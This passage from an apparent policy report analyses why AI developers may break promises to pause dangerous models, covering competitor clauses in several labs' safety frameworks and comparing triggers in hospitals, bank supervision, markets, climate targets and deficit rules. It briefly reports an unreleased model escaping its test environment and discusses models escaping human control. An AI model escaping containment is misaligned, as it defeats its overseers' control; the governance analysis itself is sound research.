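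Liang's experiments come closest to testing this prediction because both kinds of decision-maker had the same rule. Newcomers were about eight points less likely to continue in the first experiment and nine in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. The first experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so a difference of that size would be hard to detect. The prediction is plausible, but its support comes mostly from comparisons in which the newcomers had no rule to apply.

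A dangerous model also differs from a failing product in who benefits from stopping. In almost all of this research, stopping was good for the organisation, and the decision-maker's pride or optimism made it harder. Holding back a dangerous model costs the company money, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A new decision-maker from another part of the company might read the test results more fairly and still have the same commercial reasons to release the model. To remove those reasons, the decision would have to go to someone whose pay and position don't depend on the release, usually someone outside the company.

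## Why a promise to stop is harder to keep when rivals carry on

Forgetting, pride and optimism can prevent a developer from carrying out a promised response. But leaders who remember the promise, read the test results fairly and have the same aims as before may still break it, because a promise that was worth making may not be worth keeping when the time comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and competition makes it worse.

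### Time inconsistency

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper on economic policy. One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build dams there, so that people settle elsewhere. But if people build there anyway, the government does better to protect them than to let them flood. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build. The government's aims haven't changed, but once the houses exist, its original plan is no longer the best way to achieve them.

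An AI developer that promises to stop gets many of the benefits early. Customers and staff may trust it more, governments may feel less need to regulate it, and rivals may publish promises of their own. The main drawback comes later, when the developer has a dangerous model and must hold it back. By then it has already had the early benefits, so its leaders have reason to weigh only what they can still gain or lose.

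Leaders can also have a good reason to break a promise, such as new evidence that the threshold was too cautious. This is different from time inconsistency, but outsiders will struggle to tell the two apart, because leaders who just want to release the model can give the same explanation.

### What makes a promise credible

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own choices. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy believes it will fight.

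Another way is to make breaking a promise worse for the person who made it. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim give the kidnapper evidence of something shameful the victim has done. The kidnapper could then believe the promise, because he could expose the victim for breaking it.

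Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a similar distinction to ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that also apply to companies. First, the penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh what the promise-maker could gain by breaking it, and AI may have made that gain far larger since the promise was made. Second, the people in charge, or their aims, may have changed. Both difficulties are probably milder for a developer, because a company answers to courts and customers in a way that a dominant state may not.

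A developer cannot easily make a promise to stop irreversible, because it can change its mind as long as it has the model's weights and the computers to run them. Whether it keeps a voluntary commitment therefore depends mostly on the consequences of breaking it, such as lost trust, resignations and, where a law applies, legal penalties.

### A keep-or-break test

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A developer that weighs only future costs keeps its promise if

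$$rT < P + aH$$

Here $r$ is the loss from each month of delay, $T$ is the number of months, $P$ is the penalty for breaking the promise, $H$ is the expected harm from going ahead, and $a$ is the share of that harm that stopping would avert. The left side is the total loss from keeping the promise, and the right side is the total loss from breaking it. Both sides need the same units, so $H$ is the harm as the company's leaders weigh it, which may be less than the harm to everyone.

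Suppose, using invented numbers, that $r = 2$, $T = 3$, $P = 1$ and $H = 8$. The delay costs $2 \times 3 = 6$. If no other company has a comparable model, stopping averts all the harm, so $a = 1$ and breaking the promise costs $1 + 8 = 9$. The developer keeps its promise because breaking it costs more than the delay.

Now suppose rivals release similar models with weak safeguards. Many people who would have misused the developer's model can use a rival's instead, so stopping averts only 40 percent of the harm ($a = 0.4$). The developer then loses $1 + 3.2 = 4.2$ by breaking the promise, which is less than 6, so it breaks the promise. The model is as dangerous as before, but the developer has less to gain from holding it back. With these numbers, the decision changes when $a$ falls to 0.625.

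Competition also raises $r$, because a developer that delays may lose customers and staff to rivals for good. Without rivals, it would mostly just postpone its income. If $r$ rises from 2 to 3, the developer loses 9 by delaying and no longer has a clear reason to keep its promise, even if stopping would avert all the harm.

| Situation | Cost of keeping the promise | Cost of breaking it | Result |
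|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close ($a = 1$) | 6 | 9 | Kept |
| Rivals carry on ($a = 0.4$) | 6 | 4.2 | Broken |
| Rivals carry on and take customers ($a = 0.4$, $r = 3$) | 9 | 4.2 | Broken |
| Rivals carry on, but the penalty is larger ($a = 0.4$, $P = 4$) | 6 | 7.2 | Kept |
| Rivals carry on, but the delay is short ($a = 0.4$, $T = 1.5$) | 3 | 4.2 | Kept |

Even without competitors, a developer may break its promise because its leaders give too little weight to harm to outsiders. If they give that harm half its proper weight, $H$ falls to 4, and the developer loses less by breaking the promise (5) than by delaying (6).

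Competition does not rule out short delays. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was postponing the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI had paused frontier training that August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). But Amodei described Anthropic's delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular incident, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would keep a promise to stop for as long as it needed to get its safeguards ready.

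### Larger penalties and shared promises

In the example with $a = 0.4$, the penalty must exceed 2.8 for the developer to keep its promise. If competition has also raised $r$ to 3, the penalty must exceed 5.8. A penalty that was large enough when the developer made its promise may therefore be too small once the race speeds up.

When rivals make the same promise, $a$ changes instead. If every company with a comparable model also stops, $a$ returns to 1, and the original penalty of 1 is enough for the developer in the example to keep its promise.

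However, the monthly cost of delay may not fall, because a developer that goes ahead while everyone else waits could win customers from all of them. If that made each month worth 4, keeping the promise would cost 12 and breaking it only 9. The arrangement is more stable if companies can quickly detect cheating and would then resume work themselves, because the cheat's advantage would be brief. Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into a series of small ones, so that anyone who cheats early loses the benefit of the rest.

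Companies made the Seoul pledge of 2024 together, but each set its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the pledge. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

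Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies neither the first limit nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Until companies settle those details, they cannot tell whether a rival is cheating.

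### What the competitor clauses allow

Some developers' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax or reconsider a commitment because of what its rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models. The reasoning behind these clauses is that stopping achieves little when $a$ is low.

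The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risk a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model that reaches either of the framework's two capability thresholds, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

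The marginal-risk section does not name a decision-maker. Elsewhere in the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The group also considers rivals' models when judging whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. Rivals can therefore influence a decision even if OpenAI does not use the marginal-risk section or meet its three conditions. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

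Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", which the company would use only in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. According to Williams and colleagues, the company might then lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

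Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the only situations in which the company promises to delay, rather than those in which it may relax such a promise. These situations involve "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
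- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their protections.

If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company also promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, the situation that most resembles a race. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and in the current text it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision open.

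Anthropic's promise to match competitors' protections is also hard to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 0.8 chance of getting such evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four would be $0.8^4$, or about 0.41.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment justifies going ahead. If the argument depends heavily on risks from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and how that information affected its assessment. No other developer discussed here has such a clear requirement for approval from people outside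 management.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September 2025. The September version still allows the company to adjust its recommended security if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security", so the recommendation can depend on what rivals have released. Google DeepMind does not say there who would decide.

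In Meta's February 2025 framework, rivals' models can affect whether the condition is met. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival already offers a model that could do the same damage, Meta's model may never meet the condition, so nobody has to decide to loosen the response. Meta does not explain how it would apply this test or specify in the definition who would apply it.

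| Developer and date of text | What must be true of rivals | Effect on the commitment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, subject to three conditions | Leadership, with board oversight |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One is close, and not all can show strong safety | No promise to delay | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if rivals' risks are a major part of the case |
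| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | The company may adjust its security level | Not named in the passage |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another model could enable the same catastrophe | The model may not meet the condition | Not named in the definition |

### The dispute over competitor clauses

The best argument for competitor clauses is that they give the public a more accurate idea of what to expect from a company that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure. Williams and Freund take this view of Anthropic's 2026 policy, and consider it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but that people could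 easily see its policy as a case of "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens.

A clause may also prevent a sacrifice that isn't worth making. In the example with $a = 0.4$, the developer would give up 6 to avert harm that it values at 3.2. Anthropic adds that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections could set the pace.

But a company that uses such a clause has to estimate $a$, and it benefits from a low estimate. Williams and colleagues argue that even a company acting in good faith would find the estimate hard to make. It must first judge whether a rival's model has passed a threshold, and Anthropic was unsure about this even for its own Claude Opus 4. Then it must judge the rival's safeguards, which may be confidential. Finally, it must show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk.

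For several reasons, $a$ may be higher than it looks. A terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous, may find it hard to switch, or may achieve more by using two models together. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model, whoever made it.

A rival makes the least difference to $a$ when the danger is that a model escapes human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping, and note that two such models could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance is 1.99 percent, and stopping one model while the rival carries on reduces it to 1 percent. That averts 99 percent of the risk the stopped model would pose alone, so $a$ is 0.99.

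Even accurate estimates can lead to a bad result when each company makes its own. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, so $a$ is zero for each of them, even though together they caused the death. AI companies could likewise each find that stopping alone would achieve little, even if a joint stop would achieve a great deal.

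A developer that weakens its safeguards because of a reckless rival can also give every other developer another example to cite for doing the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but that limit still depends on how protective the rival is. If six developers each weakened their safeguards and raised the total risk by 5 percent of its original level, each could call its own contribution minor, but the total would be 30 percent higher.

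The dates are consistent with companies following one another. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind and Meta published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April. But the companies may have been responding separately to the same pressure, and Google DeepMind later removed the broadest sentence from its exception. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that it feared one developer pausing while others pressed on without strong safeguards, but that this had not yet happened, so arguments about what these clauses will do still rest mostly on prediction.

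In the keep-or-break test with $a = 0.4$ and a penalty of 1, the developer goes ahead with or without a competitor clause, though a clause at least gives the public fair warning. With a penalty of 4, the developer would keep an unconditional promise, but it would go ahead if the promise had a clause, because using a published exception does not break its word and so avoids most of the penalty. This suggests that competitor clauses do little harm while the penalties for breaking a promise are weak, and matter more as the penalties grow.

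## How often agreed warning signs lead to action in hospitals, banks and markets

Hospitals, bank supervisors and stock exchanges have rules that tie a response to a measurable warning sign, and have used them far more often than AI developers have used theirs. The rules differ in how much they depend on human judgement. On a hospital ward, a nurse or doctor has to decide to call for help. Under US banking law, supervisors must act once a bank's capital falls below a set level. On a stock exchange, trading stops automatically.

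### Hospitals: someone has to call

Patients who suffer a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward often have abnormal vital signs for some time beforehand. In 1989 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up a medical emergency team to reach such patients sooner, according to *Rapid response systems* (2008), and many other hospitals have since done the same. Staff should call the team when a patient meets any of several criteria, even if they don't know what is wrong. *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?* (Marshall, Kitto and colleagues, 2011) gives a typical list, which includes a pulse above 130, more than 30 breaths a minute, and blood pressure below 90 despite treatment.

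This rule should be easy to follow because most of the criteria are numbers, the team is ready to come, and a false alarm takes up little more than the team's time.

The largest test of such teams is the MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in the *Lancet* in 2005. They randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (2009) reports that the researchers measured outcomes for two months, gave the hospitals introducing teams four months to train staff, and then followed both groups for six months. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

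One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team. They had called it for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Four months of preparation may also have been too short. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* (2007) compares MERIT's 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions with 48.7 per 1,000 patients at a hospital that had prepared for a year. But the second figure covers only patients who had major surgery, so preparation may explain just part of the gap.

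The criteria had problems too. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)* (2015), the plan for a later trial, reports that fewer than half of MERIT's urgent intensive-care patients had met them. It also reports that hospitals with and without an emergency team referred about 90 percent of the patients who met the criteria to intensive-care staff. Many patients whose nurses and doctors never called the team therefore probably got help some other way, though perhaps later than the rule intended.

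Later studies have measured how often staff fail to call, or call late, when a patient meets the criteria. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (2016) found this in 22.1 percent of 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital, and *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (2015) cites a rate of about 22 percent. Both figures are shares of calls eventually made, so they leave out patients for whom nobody ever called and probably understate the problem.

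In *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (2012), Shearer, Marshall and colleagues surveyed wards in four Melbourne hospitals and found that 42 percent of the patients who met the criteria for calling for help had not received the right response. About 69 percent of staff recognised that their patient met the criteria, and about 76 percent were quite or very concerned. Interviews with 91 staff members pointed mainly to social reasons for not calling, including unwritten rules about how things were done on their ward.

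Marshall and colleagues had suspected something similar when planning the research. A ward may expect its staff to try other sources of help first, and staff are less likely to call an emergency team that has criticised a previous caller. *Rapid response systems* describes nurses who recorded a patient's decline but lacked the authority and training to act on it, while the problem passed up the medical hierarchy for hours or even days.

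Calls can also fail before anyone has to make a decision. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* (2016) divides failures into detection, recording and action. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies, lists missing measurements among the causes. Of the 62 Spanish hospitals in *National Survey* (2022), 27 took vital signs only once per shift and only half measured breathing rate. None had an alarm that went straight to the emergency team.

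### Banks: the law tells supervisors to act

During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let many failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Under the version in force during the 2008 financial crisis, a bank had to produce a plan to restore its capital if it counted as undercapitalized, for example because its capital was below 8 percent of its assets, adjusted for their riskiness. If a stricter measure of capital fell to 2 percent of total assets, supervisors generally had to close the bank within 90 days.

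The rule was rarely tested until 2007, because the economy was strong and few banks failed. More than 300 then failed by the end of 2010, costing the fund that insures deposits almost $60 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the rule had performed from 2006 to September 2010.

According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell below the threshold, and 270 of them failed. Most of the rest were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 were open, adequately capitalized and off the official list of problem banks. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without triggering the rule. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by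 1 to 3 percentage points, but this effect was not statistically significant.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the inspectors general of three federal agencies found that supervisors had generally taken the steps the rule required and had promptly closed banks whose capital was nearly gone. They concluded that this had limited the kind of leniency seen in the 1980s. Some state supervisors faced strong pressure to keep banks open, and federal officials told GAO that the rule had helped them resist it.

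The rule took effect too late. A bank's loans can go bad long before it records the losses that reduce its capital. In the third quarter of 2007, bad loans made up 2.22 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 0.78 percent at similar healthy banks. A bank can also delay recording its losses, and supervisors rely largely on figures that banks report each quarter. Nearly half of the failed banks had spent two or fewer quarters below the threshold. Of the 270 banks that triggered the rule and failed, 40 percent were already in one of the two worst categories when it first applied to them.

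Supervisors often knew about the problems much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Supervisors could have used other powers during that time, but many waited. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no other kind of enforcement action until their last 180 days. For later failures, the share fell to about 22 percent.

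Section 39 of the same 1991 law let supervisors act against poor management or risky lending before a bank's capital fell. It left far more to their judgement, and only one of the four federal agencies made much use of it, to demand improvement plans from 21 banks. The supervisors said that other powers were more flexible and just as effective, so rarely using section 39 doesn't mean they did nothing. But the inspectors general found that supervisors still struggled to restrain banks while the risky business was profitable, as they had in the 1980s.

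GAO recommended that supervisors consider adding earlier triggers, such as one based on the quality of a bank's loans. It acknowledged that a more sensitive trigger would catch more failing banks but would also burden more healthy ones.

### Credit Suisse: the ratio held and the bonds were wiped out anyway

Banks sell Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds with a trigger written into the contract. Typically, the bonds turn into shares or lose their value when the bank's capital ratio falls below a set level. They pay relatively high interest because investors can lose their money if the bank gets into trouble. The bonds are meant to absorb losses without waiting for a court or a government to decide who should bear them.

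Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had triggers set at capital ratios of 7 percent or lower. The bank reported a ratio of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022. Within three months, however, so many customers had withdrawn their money that it could not survive alone. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over, and the regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs.

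The capital trigger had not been reached, so FINMA (2023) justified the order by citing a clause that allowed a write-off in a "Viability Event", which included extraordinary government support. Credit Suisse had just received emergency loans with a government guarantee. FINMA also relied on an emergency ordinance, which the government had amended that same day to let FINMA order a write-off.

About 3,000 investors challenged the order to write off Credit Suisse's bonds. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked it, holding in *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) that no viability event had occurred, because the bank still met its capital requirements and the government's support had given it cash rather than capital. The court also found the new power unconstitutional. CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*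 (2025), a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, notes that Credit Suisse had said in an email on the day of the write-off that the bonds' terms did not allow one.

CDBF nevertheless criticises the court for considering only the capital ratio. Depositors had lost confidence in Credit Suisse, and in CDBF's view the bank was already certain to fail without new capital, whatever its last reported ratio. FINMA appealed the decision (Swissinfo's *FINMA appeals decision on Credit Suisse AT1 bonds*). The bond case was still pending in October 2026, when the Federal Supreme Court upheld the government's cancellation of bonuses at the bank (Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026)).

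The capital ratio had the same weakness as the American rule, since it looked healthy while the bank was collapsing. American supervisors had often used their discretion to delay, but in this case the authorities acted. The write-off helped make the takeover acceptable to UBS, and the bondholders bore the loss. How people use discretion depends partly on what they want and who bears the loss.

### Stock markets: nobody has to decide

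US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, the index fell by 7 percent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading stopped all four times.

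The rule works so reliably because computers recalculate the index continuously from public prices, so they detect immediately when the condition is met, and there is little room to dispute it. Halting trading needs no preparation, and a mistaken halt interrupts trading for 15 minutes. People who would lose money from a particular halt also cannot argue against it.

A halt can take effect without stopping the fall in prices. On 16 March 2020, the index closed about 12 percent down despite a halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without them. Whether an automatic rule is triggered also depends on where its threshold is set. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares plunged and recovered within minutes without reaching the threshold then in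 force, which regulators later lowered.

Critics argue that traders who expect a halt will rush to sell before it, and so help to trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a halt rule makes prices more volatile and a large fall more likely.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this criticism. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5 percent and for the rest of the day after it fell 7 percent. Because the two thresholds were so close, traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The halts worked exactly as written. They closed the market early on the rule's first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule.

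An AI developer could similarly respond to an approaching threshold by rushing out a model before a stricter test applies. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to set the date and content of a test before anyone knows which model will face it.

### What goes with firing

| Trigger | How current the measure is | Judgement needed | Cost of responding | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital emergency call | Often hours old | Staff must notice and call | Low | Often missed or late |
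| US bank capital rule | Quarterly, and slow to show losses | Little | High | Usually carried out, but late |
| US bank management standards (section 39) | Depends on examinations | A lot | Varies | Rarely used |
| Credit Suisse bonds, capital ratio | Slow to show the crisis | Little | High, for bondholders | Never reached |
| Credit Suisse bonds, viability event | Judged on the day | A lot | High, for bondholders | Carried out at once, then disputed in court |
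| US market halt | Continuous | None | Low | Four out of four in March 2020 |

The most reliable trigger uses a current measure, leaves no discretion, and calls for a response that is easy to carry out and reverse. Hospital calls are easy to make, but staff still miss many of them, so an easy response is not enough. Closing a bank is expensive and practically irreversible, yet supervisors did it when the law specified when to act and left them little choice, so an easy response isn't always necessary. However, the supervisors did not own the banks they closed.

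These comparisons can't show how much each feature contributes. People are most willing to automate a response when a mistake would do little damage, so the success of market halts is weak evidence of what would happen if a company automated a long and costly delay. China's regulator abandoned its automatic rule within days after it repeatedly closed the market.

An AI capability threshold mostly lacks all three features. Developers test a model at intervals, and the results usually need interpretation. The company's own leaders normally decide what the results mean and what to do. Delaying a release can cost months of income, but it is easier to reverse than closing a bank because the developer can still release the model later.

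Section 39, under which supervisors had to judge whether a profitable and apparently healthy business was taking too much risk, is probably the trigger in the table closest to AI developers' commitments. AI developers are in a weaker position than those supervisors because they are judging themselves. They could still make the first response small and automatic, as stock exchanges do. For example, a worrying test result could block a model's release for two weeks while people outside the project review it. Deciding whether to delay longer would still be difficult, but the release would already be on hold when the company decided.

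## What organisations do when a public rule starts to hurt

AI developers write their own commitments and can rewrite them, unlike nurses and bank supervisors, who work under rules that other people wrote. This makes developers more like a company with a climate target or a legislature with a deficit limit. When such a promise becomes hard to keep, the organisation can miss the target openly, stop mentioning it, or redefine it.

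### Climate targets that disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) follows 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting carbon emissions were due in 2020. The companies had reported their targets to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

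They counted a target as met if the company reported meeting it, and as failed if the company's last report, in 2021, showed it had fallen short. They counted a target as disappeared if the company kept reporting to CDP but dropped the unfinished target before 2021.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
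|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Companies silently dropped their targets more than three times as often as they reported missing them. In the energy industry, only two companies reported a failure, while about 39 percent silently dropped their targets.

Some of the companies that stopped reporting on their targets were doing well and had moved on to more ambitious ones. But where a company had promised to cut its total emissions by a set amount, the researchers could check its later emissions, and they found that companies would have missed 63.2 percent of these unreported targets. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that stopped reporting, about 202 more would have failed, and the failure rate would be about 28 percent instead of 8.5 percent. The pandemic explains little of this, since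 only 15 percent of the 320 stopped reporting in 2020.

A company can also stop mentioning a target and replace it with new ones. When 2020 arrived, the airline Finnair left its old target out of its financial statements and set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

The companies that missed their targets faced almost no penalty. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices when the outcomes became public. Compared with companies that had met their targets, those that failed saw no significant drop in media sentiment or environmental ratings, except that one rating firm gave lower scores to those that had missed easy targets. Yet announcing the targets had improved both ratings and media sentiment years before the companies had to meet them.

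The three companies whose failures reached the news had all admitted them in their own sustainability reports. Two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, made headlines for missing their targets. Their shares then did about 5.8 and 4.2 percent worse than expected over roughly two weeks, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases can't establish that the headlines were responsible. If they were, Kraft Heinz and FedEx suffered consequences that other companies avoided by not disclosing their failures.

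Tougher rules may encourage companies to let their targets disappear. In countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, fewer companies met their targets and more targets disappeared. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure might rather let a target disappear than miss it. Another possible explanation is that companies elsewhere reported their successes less accurately. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press.

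An AI developer would struggle to drop its whole safety framework without anyone noticing, because few companies have one and outsiders compare the versions. A single promise in it, such as to run a test by a certain date, could more easily lapse unnoticed.

Most of the companies did report meeting their targets, though they were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that countries and companies were still adding net zero targets despite a political backlash, and that "rollbacks remain the exception". But many net zero targets aren't due until the middle of the century, so they are easy to leave in place for now.

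### Deficit limits that moved

In 1985 the US federal deficit reached $212 billion, and Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to force itself to reduce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains that the act set a limit on the deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than a small margin, the president had to order automatic cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. The act protected Social Security and many other benefits, so the remaining programmes would face larger cuts.

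Senator Phil Gramm later said that the law's purpose was to "force compromise and action" through the threat of the cuts, and never to set them off.

The Supreme Court struck down the mechanism in 1986 because it let an official of the legislature compel the president to act. Congress repaired it in 1987. By then the deficit was proving harder to reduce than expected, and Congress raised the limits in the same law.

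| Fiscal year | Deficit limit under the 1985 law ($ billion) | Deficit limit under the 1987 law ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 |
| 1992 | none set | 28 |
| 1993 | none set | 0 |

Automatic cuts for 1988 took effect briefly, but Congress rescinded them, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The government could meet the new limit for 1989 with very little deficit reduction.

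In the autumn of 1990, the forecast deficit for 1991 was $147.3 billion, against a limit of $64 billion. The law required cuts of about $83 billion, roughly a third of the funding for the programmes it covered. Instead, President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. The legislation enacting the plan also replaced the fixed deficit targets with caps on annual spending and a pay-as-you-go rule, under which Congress had to offset the cost of new benefits or tax cuts.

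Gramm could fairly call this a success, since the threat of cuts had helped produce a compromise. But Congress had changed the rule twice, and its eventual response was not the one it had promised. The automatic cuts also became less believable as the deficit rose further above its limit, because the cuts had to be larger and Congress had more reason to change the law. A developer's promise to halt until its safeguards are ready could have the same weakness, because the halt would be longest when the safeguards were furthest from ready.

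Congress eventually got around the replacement rule too. In December 2002 it reset the pay-as-you-go balance to zero so that the rule would not trigger cuts the following year.

Congress could also satisfy the original law without fixing the underlying problem. Officials measured the forecast deficit in August, so delaying a payment past the period they were measuring could lower the figure. Selling public assets lowered it for only one year.

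### How often European governments comply

The European Union also limits its members' budgets, and there are enough cases to calculate a compliance rate. The best-known limits are a deficit of 3 percent of GDP and a debt of 60 percent of GDP. Two others limit the growth of spending and the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with these four rules, without allowing for the exceptions in EU law.

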